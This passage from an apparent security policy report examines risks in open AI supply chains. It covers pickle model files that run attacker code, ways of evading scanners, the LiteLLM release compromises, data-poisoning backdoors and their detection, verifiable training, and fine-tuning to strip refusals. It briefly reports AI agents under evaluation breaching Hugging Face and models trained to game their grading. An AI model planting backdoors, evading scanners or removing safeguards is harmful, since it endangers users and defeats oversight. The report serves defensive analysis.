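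Those who oppose legal duties for anyone argue that rules produce paperwork, as the budget office did when it withdrew the attestation forms. They also argue that companies will secure the code they depend on if governments help them coordinate, and Gold Eagle relies on this argument. Voluntary effort has achieved a good deal, including the repair of OpenSSL after Heartbleed. But companies can still free-ride, as in the example of the $50,000 review, and coordination alone does not prevent this.

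There is little evidence yet on which approach works. Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act has been compulsory for only three months, and ENISA's first report on trends is not due until 2028. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported an OpenSSF survey in which 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the law and unready for its deadline. This is less alarming because many of them have no duties under the law, but they may be surprised when manufacturers start asking them questions.

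During Project Glasswing, organisations with paid staff made repairs faster. This hints that legal duties on manufacturers will improve shared components mainly if the manufacturers respond by paying people to work on them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to share the repairs they write, but not to pay the maintainer who has to review them.

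## Malicious model files and flaws in the software that runs models

The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to check the free components in the products they sell. If a product uses an open-weight model, those components include the model's files, which usually come from a hub such as Hugging Face, and the open-source programs that load and run the model. Attackers can use either to break into an organisation that uses the product, such as a bank, with much the same methods they use on ordinary software. They don't have to change how the model behaves, though they can also hide harmful behaviour in its weights.

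### Why opening a model file can run code

Weights are only numbers, so a file of weights could be harmless. Many model files are riskier because they are saved with pickle, Python's standard tool for saving objects. Pickle writes a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can make Python call a particular function, because Python can rebuild some objects only by running code. PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, stores pickle data inside a ZIP file.

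An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker takes a working model and adds an instruction to call `os.system`, a function that runs any command on the computer.
2. A developer at the bank downloads the file and opens it with a program that accepts pickle files without restrictions.
3. Python follows the instructions and runs the attacker's command with the developer's own permissions, before the model has answered a single question.

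The command might open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run more commands. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. An npm package can similarly run a harmful script during installation, but developers know that a package is code, whereas they may think of a model as data.

Safer formats have no executable instructions. A safetensors file contains a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, which the loading program only has to copy into memory. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) classes safetensors among the formats that prevent code execution by design. GGUF, another common format, also stores only weights.

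However, these formats protect only the weights file, and a model with a new design often needs its own Python code to use the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Loading it with the option `trust_remote_code=True` lets a software library download Python files from the model's page and run them. The team found around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. Even if the weights are stored as safetensors, an attacker could copy a respected model, add malware to its code and publish the result as an improved version.

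### What scanners catch and how many malicious models they find

Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous instructions by checking them against lists of allowed and forbidden patterns, which *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) calls inherently incomplete. If a list forbids `os.system`, an attacker can look for another Python function that does the same job. Attackers can also pack the file in a type of archive that the scanner doesn't open, or damage it so that the scanner fails but PyTorch still loads it.

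A stricter scanner, such as PickleBall, permits only the functions that a particular kind of model needs. According to Ali and Case, PickleBall blocked the malicious models in its tests but also refused to load 20% of the harmless ones. A bank that uses three models could accept that error rate, but Hugging Face, which hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, could hardly reject so many legitimate ones.

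Ali and Case built a tool, ModelShield, that runs each model in a separate process and monitors the process's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or contact another computer. They used it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. One opened a reverse shell and went undetected for three days, by which time it had been downloaded 108 times. Another collected information about the victim's machine and sent it out.

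When Ali and Case tested four existing scanners on the 41 malicious models, ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. PickleScan is part of Hugging Face's checks. The comparison favours ModelShield, because the sample contains only models that ModelShield had caught. ModelShield can miss malware that does nothing during the test, such as malware that waits for a certain date.

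Running each model takes longer than reading its files, but ModelShield took a median of only 12.3 seconds per model. At that speed, 100 machines could check 2.1 million models in about three days, though the largest models would take much longer.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle because malicious models are rare. Suppose 40 of 100,000 models are malicious, and a scanner catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The scanner would raise about 1,030 alarms, and only 32 would be real. Staff who find nothing wrong in 97 of every 100 alarms may stop checking them carefully.

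All 41 malicious models were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. At that rate, the 40,000 models from the other two hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle, would have included about 16. They included none, which is probably not due to chance. Attackers may prefer the hub with the most users.

An earlier project, MalHug, traced suspicious code through model files and dataset scripts on Hugging Face and identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, reports that the security company JFrog found 400 among over a million. These figures don't show whether the problem is growing, because the methods differ and Ali and Case looked only at recent uploads, before the hub had much time to remove malicious ones. They also measure uploads, so a bank can't use them to estimate how likely its next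 download is to be malicious. A model from a well-known developer's real account is much safer than a random upload.

### Lookalike and reused names

Attackers therefore try to look like well-known developers. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an official OpenAI project and reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The repository's loading script installed a program that stole credentials. CipherWatch's estimate that 244,000 users ran the script is doubtful, because outsiders can count downloads but not how many people run the file. The high ranking may have misled people who took popularity as a sign of safety.

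A developer who types the right model name could still download a malicious model if someone else has taken over that name. Programs usually request a model by its account and model name, such as `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1`. If a developer deleted an account and the hub let a stranger register the same name, every program that still requested the old model would receive whatever the stranger had uploaded in its place. A hub can prevent this by never reissuing names. A bank can protect itself by recording a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) when it first checks a model, then rejecting any later download with a different hash.

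### The LiteLLM attacks of March and October 2026

Attackers also target the programs that connect a company to its models. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets developers call more than 100 language-model services in a single format. Companies can also run it as a gateway, a server that forwards all their staff's requests to those services. The gateway stores the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database, so an intruder on that server can take them all, as *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains.

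The March attack resulted from the compromise of Trivy, the vulnerability scanner. LiteLLM's build system ran the malicious version of Trivy, which searched the build machine's memory and sent the attackers LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 24 March the attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords, cloud keys and access tokens. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots then flooded the public page where users were discussing the attack.

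LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, a more reliable figure because PyPI runs the registry. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in that time. Normal traffic was about 1,700 installations a minute, or some 258,000 over the whole period, so nearly half of the installations fetched the newest version automatically. The rest avoided the malware because they had pinned LiteLLM to an exact version. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* warns that estimates of the damage vary considerably.

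LiteLLM then built a new release system with stronger checks, but the October attackers used that system to publish their malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.

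On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor login, so the attacker did not need the second factor. The attacker also used the token to steal tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off other restrictions, then started a release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule anyway, but says someone would have been more likely to notice.

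| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time available on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the program) | Not affected | Malicious for up to 2 hours 34 minutes |

The October download count comes from the security company Wiz, as reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program in use did not involve LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the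 release.

A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided both attacks. Using closed models would not have helped, because LiteLLM also connects companies to closed models and stores the keys for them.

### Flaws in open-source AI software

Most known flaws in AI software are of familiar kinds. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched GitHub's security advisories for terms related to language models and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026. About 65% were rated high or critical in severity, and about a fifth had no fix when the team collected the data.

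The most common weakness, with 24 cases, let an attacker insert code into a program. Another 22 cases involved unsafe loading of untrusted data, the same kind of mistake that makes pickle files dangerous. One of these was in vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers. Many other cases let an attacker insert operating system commands. The team found no new class of coding weakness, but one would be hard to see in GitHub's advisories because they classify flaws with a standard list of weakness types. The advisories also cover only software packages, not the behaviour of model weights.

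The team then read 100 of the advisories to see how an attacker would reach each flaw, and could put an advisory in several categories:

- 44 involved the supply chain, such as a flawed plug-in or dependency.
- 20 involved a model with more permissions than it needed.
- 18 involved prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a model disregard its operator's instructions.

These problems can combine. Suppose a customer sends a bank's chatbot a message containing a hidden command. The model passes the text to a tool that doesn't check it, and the server runs the command. This kind of coding mistake is old, but strangers can now reach it through the model. Seven of the 100 advisories combined prompt injection, careless handling of the model's output and excessive permissions.

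Popular AI projects also lacked basic protections. In late 2024 the funding project Alpha-Omega helped arrange a check of 25 of them, including Ollama and llama.cpp, which run models on a user's own computer. Korczynski and Korczynski, who carried it out, found that:

- 20 projects had dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and five had at least 100 such dependencies.
- 19 did not run automated security analysis on their code.
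- 16 had no security policy telling people how to report a flaw.
- None consistently had two maintainers approve each change.
- None checked a signature, a hash or a statement of origin for the outside data it used.

The 20 projects with vulnerable dependencies make up 80% of the sample. Black Duck found known vulnerabilities in 87% of commercial codebases, so by this rough measure AI projects were no worse than other software. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code, which users are less likely to deploy.

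Twelve projects had no published vulnerabilities from the previous two years, but Korczynski and Korczynski found no sign that anyone had looked for any. The reviewers spent only four hours reading each project's code and found ten flaws specific to language models. In one project they set up fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it fail. The fuzzing found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of which mattered for security. Safetensors does not remove this kind of risk, because a file without instructions can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. The review is now almost two years old, and some of the projects may have improved since.

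### Package-registry rules for model hubs

CISA advised in 2024 that model hubs should work towards the security principles it had developed with the open-source community for package registries. npm, PyPI and three other registries were already acting on those principles. Hubs have adopted some similar measures. For example, Hugging Face scans uploads, and its software library requires the user's permission before running a model's custom code. But permission is a weak safeguard if people grant it by habit. Siddiq and colleagues also found widespread reliance on unsafe defaults and uneven enforcement across the five hubs they studied.

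The clearest gap is in the signing of models. Verma and Patel, who work for a security vendor, say that developers rarely sign models and that checks of file hashes are seldom compulsory. A hub could require signatures, but these would protect users only if the programs that load models also checked them. None of the 25 projects in the Alpha-Omega check did so. Hubs could also require two-factor login for everyone who publishes, as PyPI has since the start of 2024, though this would not stop someone with a stolen token like the one in the October LiteLLM attack.

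In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but the break-in shows that a hub is a single point of failure. A bank can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of each model it has checked and loading that copy. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive.

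## Whether a downloaded model can be inspected, repaired or recalled

A bank that keeps its own copy of Kimi K3 can use a hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file, but the hash doesn't show how the model will behave. With open-source software, the bank's programmers could read the code, rebuild the program from it, propose a change to the maintainers, start a fork or install a patch. In October 2026 Zingg and colleagues examined an assumption behind many arguments for open models, that published weights allow much the same. They concluded that even a fully open model protects its users much less than open-source software does.

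They distinguish four adversaries, each with a counterpart in software:

- A malicious user attacks only through the text the model receives. This person may trick a model into giving forbidden help (a jailbreak), or hide instructions on a product page so that someone else's shopping agent buys the more expensive item.
- An outside poisoner posts harmful text on websites from which developers collect training data, or passes off altered weights as the original. The software counterpart is a supply-chain attacker.
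- A malicious insider works for the developer and changes the data, code or weights while evading the company's own checks.
- A malicious developer is a whole organisation that releases a model designed to pass audits and still act against its users, for example by secretly sending out their data. The counterpart is a dishonest software vendor.

Publishing source code can help against all four. Zingg and colleagues argue that publishing a model does not, because several operations that make open code safer barely work on weights.

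### Reading the weights and the data

A programmer who reads Log4j's code can follow a visitor's name into the directory lookup and see the danger. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, because training produces billions of numbers with no clear link between any one of them and what the model does.

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's parts produce its behaviour. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into parts that people can understand. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons included the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the concern that models increasingly reason without putting it into words. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering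 a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Companies with full access to their own models do not yet have a complete explanation of them, though neither team's move shows that one is impossible. A bank with a downloaded copy has little chance of producing one.

People can read training data, but there is too much of it for one person to read. A model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need almost 1,500 years to read it all without a break.

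Searching a model's training data is practical for someone who knows what to look for. A ministry that doubts a model's high score on a public test can search the data for the test's questions. Without the data, outsiders can only guess why a model behaves as it does. Nobel and colleagues give the example of models' frequent use of the word "delve". It may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders can't confirm this.

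### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Data poisoning means adding examples to the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. To plant a backdoor, the attacker writes examples in which a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is followed by the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns to produce that behaviour when the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. Suppose a bank uses a poisoned model to review code, and the trigger is the name of the bank's payment system. The model could do well on every test and overlook flaws only in the payment system.

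Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. An attack that needed 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would require about 155,000 documents of average length, which would be hard to supply unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the data.

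The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

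The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour than gibberish may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their result shows that an attacker may need very little text, but not that anyone has compromised a commercial model with 250 web pages.

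A developer might test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed how this test can fail. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German.

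The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so longer training was not the cause.

The probable explanation is that the task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the best predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for L, the share of the teacher's behaviour that the student shows when it meets the trigger:

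L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The value q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1) raises L to 76%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect, so the closeness to the measured 72% is weak evidence for the formula.

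The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, each with an instruction to do whatever passed the grading. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when that instruction was present. When the training set was one-fifth these examples and four-fifths clean answers, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at about 4.5%.

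This is probably consistent with Souly's finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, because Souly's models always had plenty of clean text, which probably already provided the contrast that Clarke's team had to add. Clarke's language experiments used two small models and data that the researchers had built for the purpose, so nobody yet knows how common the effect is in large training runs. Even so, a developer cannot safely assume that two batches of data that each passed a test separately will be harmless together.

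### What backdoor detectors find

Anyone with the weights can search the finished model for backdoors. According to Zingg and colleagues, detectors have worked well in some tests but often miss poisoning that needs no trigger. Cryptographers have also proved that an attacker could, in theory, plant backdoors that nobody can detect even with full access to the weights.

One scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat poisoned training examples it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a planted backdoor, whose trigger involved writing obsessively about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper's own scoring method ranked the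 text second, between two meaningless results about numbers. The test covered only the sampling idea on a single backdoor, not the complete scanner.

Detection is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers switched the text from English to French or German. They used patterns of internal activity to separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the patterns that revealed the trigger were not necessarily the ones that controlled the switch, so suppressing them might not have disabled the backdoor. A bank could use such methods to investigate a phrase it already suspected, but it would first have to find the phrase.

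The bank may not need the exact phrase to trigger the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This improves a tester's chances of finding a backdoor by accident, but a filter for one known phrase may leave the backdoor usable.

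### Rebuilding a model from its data

Models have no ready equivalent of reproducible builds. A ministry that retrained a fully open model from its published data would almost certainly get different weights, even if the developer had been honest.

Rounding is one reason that repeating a training run can produce a different model. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts, and different processors combine the parts in different orders. Small differences early in training then affect every later step. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the developer cheated, but a developer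 who secretly used extra training data could blame the mismatch on rounding.

The company Gensyn has solved this problem for a small model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company fixed the order of every calculation and every piece of training text for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. It published the data, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same numbers.

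One volunteer can't replay the whole training run, but 1,000 volunteers could if each replayed about 81 of its 80,957 steps. Complete coverage matters because poisoning needs little data. If a developer had tampered with 25 steps and auditors replayed a random 1% of the run, the auditors would have a 22% chance of catching at least one tampered step (1 − 0.99²⁵). If they replayed 10%, the chance would be 93%.

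Training this way cost about five times as much as training with standard software. Open-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as a comparable OLMo model, and scores lower on standard tests. Donaghy and colleagues say the software library that fixes the order of calculations is proprietary, although the project aims to replace trust with checking.

A bank that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model has a smaller training run to check. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the contractor keeps sealed records of the training, which the auditor uses to choose which intervals of it to replay. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the typical time to catch two kinds of altered training settings by 49% and 67%. When the contractor had skipped updates in a way that did not look suspicious in the records, the audit took 38% longer.

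Attested training can be verified without repeating the training. The developer trains the model inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. So far researchers have shown that the method works only for small models and fine-tuning. The public can check the statement only if the developer also publishes the code, data and weights.

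Users who get a model's weights without its training data have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate" the model's vulnerabilities, according to CISA. The agency hopes that outsiders will check open training data for backdoors, and it suggested in 2024 that developers could also train models in a publicly verifiable way.

Zingg and colleagues' doubts are justified for today's largest models, because outsiders cannot yet verify how they were trained. Open-1B supports CISA's hope for the longer term. Verified training would rule out secret extra data, and if someone later discovered a poisoned website, users could find out which models had been trained on it. But the published data could itself contain 250 poisoned documents, and an exact replay of the training would reproduce the backdoor. Even after someone found the documents, the developer could say that a stranger had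 posted them online.

Zingg and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. A developer could publish a hash of a large dataset in advance, then use public random numbers to choose which examples to train on and in what order. A dishonest developer would then have to plant more poisoned examples to be sure of success, which would give auditors more to find.

Full openness does reduce how much users have to take on trust, as this simplified version of their comparison shows:

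| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must take on trust | The whole development process, and that the company serves the model it advertises | That the published data and code produced the weights, and that the data hides no backdoor | Little in principle. In practice, the build tools, dependencies and quality of review |
| What users can check | The model's answers | The answers, file hashes, data, code, internal activity and small parts of the training | The code, its behaviour in tests, and whether the program matches the source |
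| What a dishonest developer must conceal | Bad behaviour, from users and auditors | Bad behaviour, and any trace of it in the published material | Malicious code, from reviewers and testing tools |

A government could also require a closed developer to show its data and weights to an official auditor in private. The auditor would have the same difficulty connecting the data to the weights, and Zingg and colleagues warn that official approval could inspire more confidence than the audit justifies.

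### Proposing a change or starting a fork

Outsiders usually improve open-source software through a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can read, test and merge. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody can do this properly for a model when only its weights are open. To propose an improvement with confidence, an engineer has to predict how it will change the model's behaviour, which requires experiments with the training data. An outsider can offer a fine-tuned copy, but it may differ from the original in billions of numerical weights, which a reviewer cannot assess the way they would assess lines of code.

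Clarke and colleagues' findings suggest that contributions would be difficult to review even for a fully open model. If a stranger offered a project 10,000 training examples, a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of them, and a test model trained on them might behave normally. The examples could still create a backdoor when the project mixed them with its own data. The XZ attacker relied on test files that nobody expected to read, but those files could do nothing without an altered build script, which somebody could have found.

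Apple built Darwin, the core of its Mac operating system, on a fork of open-source code, a copy that it could develop in any direction. Someone who forks a model can't recover the training data from its weights, because training discards much of the information in that data. Nobel and colleagues compare a model to a baked cake, from which nobody can reliably work out the ingredients.

Changes to a model are also hard to carry over to the next version. A bank can often merge its edits to fast-glob into a new release automatically, but if it has fine-tuned Llama, it has to fine-tune the next version separately and repeat its tests, because the two sets of weights have no matching lines to merge.

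Teams can fork an open-weight model and take it a long way from its original purpose. A Bulgarian team made BgGPT by continuing to train Google's Gemma 2 without Google's original data, and Singapore's SEA-LION v3 builds on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. But teams can't remove something from the original training data and rebuild the model without it, which a security repair may require.

### Repairing a flawed model

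Most software patches change a few lines. A programmer can read the length check that repaired Heartbleed and see that it covers every message, without testing each one.

Developers can try to repair a model by fine-tuning it on better answers, or by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. According to Zingg and colleagues, neither method is reliable, and some attempts have left the problem in place but harder to detect. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) add in *Security practices in AI development* that unlearning can damage useful abilities, especially when the same knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses. The only sure way to remove a flaw that came from the training data is to retrain the model without that data. This is too expensive to do for every flaw, and the new model could still produce unsafe text.

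Testing cannot prove that a repair to a model has worked. Spelda and Stritecky point out that software has this problem too. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no decisions has about 1.1 trillion possible paths, far more than anyone could test. But programmers can also reason from the code, as with the Heartbleed repair. A developer who has fine-tuned a model has to rely on a sample of its answers.

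The lack of an easy repair also changes who benefits from openness. Anderson's equivalence between open and closed software depends on developers fixing each flaw when someone finds it. Zingg and colleagues think openness currently favours attackers because that condition fails for models. Attackers can use the weights to design stronger jailbreaks, and open training data to find the languages it covers least, where the model's refusals tend to be weaker. Defenders learn from the same material, and much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models comes from work on open ones, but defenders can't turn each discovery into a reliable patch.

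A bank that wants to avoid harm can still filter the model's inputs and outputs, restrict which systems the model can reach, or switch to another model. Organisations took similar emergency measures against Log4Shell while they waited for fixes from their suppliers. Zingg and colleagues object that nobody can enforce a filter on a downloaded model, but this matters mainly when the operator wants to cause harm.

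### Why a corrected release does not reach existing copies

If Moonshot found a serious flaw in Kimi K3, it could publish new weights and Hugging Face could delete the old ones, but neither step would change a copy that a bank had already downloaded. Models have no established equivalent of a package manager or automatic updater, and a bank that runs the model offline might never hear of the new version. If the bank had fine-tuned the old weights, it would have to repeat that work on the new ones.

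Correcting a flawed model does not correct the models already derived from it. If Google corrected Gemma 2, users of BgGPT, which is derived from it, would not benefit until the Bulgarian team retrained BgGPT from the corrected weights. This resembles an indirect software dependency, except that the developers at each layer have to repeat a training run instead of changing a version number.

It is unclear how often derived models inherit flaws. Some inheritance is likely because they start from the parent's weights, but further training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that switched its language, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They call earlier findings inconclusive. In one earlier experiment, backdoors that made a model produce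 gibberish survived the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, though the researchers had not planted them during initial training.

A model can also pick up traits from text that another model wrote, as the German number lists showed. Even a fully open model may inherit undesirable behaviour if its developers used a closed model to generate training examples. In the first experiments to show this hidden transfer, it happened only when both models had started from the same weights, so the risk may be largest within a family of related models.

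Old software is also hard to recall. People still download vulnerable versions of Log4j, and nobody can retrieve an old hacking tool from a criminal's computer. With most software flaws, though, the people at risk are the owner of the unpatched system and the owner's customers, so the owner has a reason to install the patch. Each installation leaves attackers with one fewer target.

This does not hold for a model that criminals use against other people. A fraudster whose old model already writes convincing letters has no reason to replace it with a safer one, and a bank that updates its own copy does not protect the victims. The developer of a closed model could change it for everyone or cut off access. That power can also hurt honest customers, as when US export controls temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A bank running its own copy of an open-weight model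 would not have lost access to it.

If the flaw is a backdoor that threatens the bank itself, the bank has as much reason to replace the model as to patch Log4j. But it first has to learn about the flaw, and Moonshot, like Apache in 2021, has no list of everyone with a copy.

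## Removing the safeguards of a released model

A criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model can alter it so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This harm has no close parallel in ordinary components. Someone who puts malicious code into fast-glob gains nothing unless they trick other people into installing it, whereas someone who removes a model's safeguards usually wants to run the altered model themselves. Hashes and signatures don't help against someone who wants the altered file, because they protect people from receiving a file other than the one they wanted.

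### Why safeguards fail on a private copy

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can check who opens an account, limit how many requests each customer sends, screen questions and answers with separate filter programs, and ban people who misuse the service. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer never contacts the developer's servers, so rate limits, access controls and monitoring lose their effect, as De Gregorio (2025) explains in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but the user can switch it off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review of 16 unsolved problems, still think publishing such filters can be very valuable.

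That leaves refusal training, which is part of the weights. A model acquires most of its knowledge in its main training, from trillions of tokens of text. The developer later trains it on a much smaller set of examples to decline certain requests. This changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues, whom O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote in *Deep Ignorance*, call such a change a "wrapper" around the model's underlying capabilities. Anyone with the weights can train the model in the opposite direction, and it has little to relearn. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers have consistently undone even the best methods within dozens of training steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples.)

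Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which people did this while fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own customer letters should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the original model passed them.

### How many altered models are in circulation

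Meta's Llama models were early targets. BadLlama showed that fine-tuning could remove Llama's safeguards, and others soon removed them from newer versions. This was cheap because fine-tuning needs far less computing power than training a model from scratch, and Meta had already paid for the training.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, so a few popular models account for much of the total. Hugging Face had flagged about one in six under its content policy.

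The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 models that had been altered to remove their safeguards and published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies of these models, which run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 newly altered models a month until late 2025, when someone released a tool that automated the alteration, and about 338 a month afterwards.

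The copies make altered models hard to suppress. One account that had published 936 of them disappeared from Hugging Face after the count, but other copies of its models remained in circulation. A hub could still make some difference, because three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies.

These totals are rough, because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the search results and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. They also count repositories, some of which may hold the same weights. The totals are a poor measure of danger too, since one altered copy of a very capable model could matter more than a thousand altered small ones. About 41% of the entries have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough for a laptop but far weaker than Kimi K3.

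Removing safeguards doesn't always work completely. In a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A model that complies may also do the task badly. For example, a small model asked for malware may write code that doesn't run.

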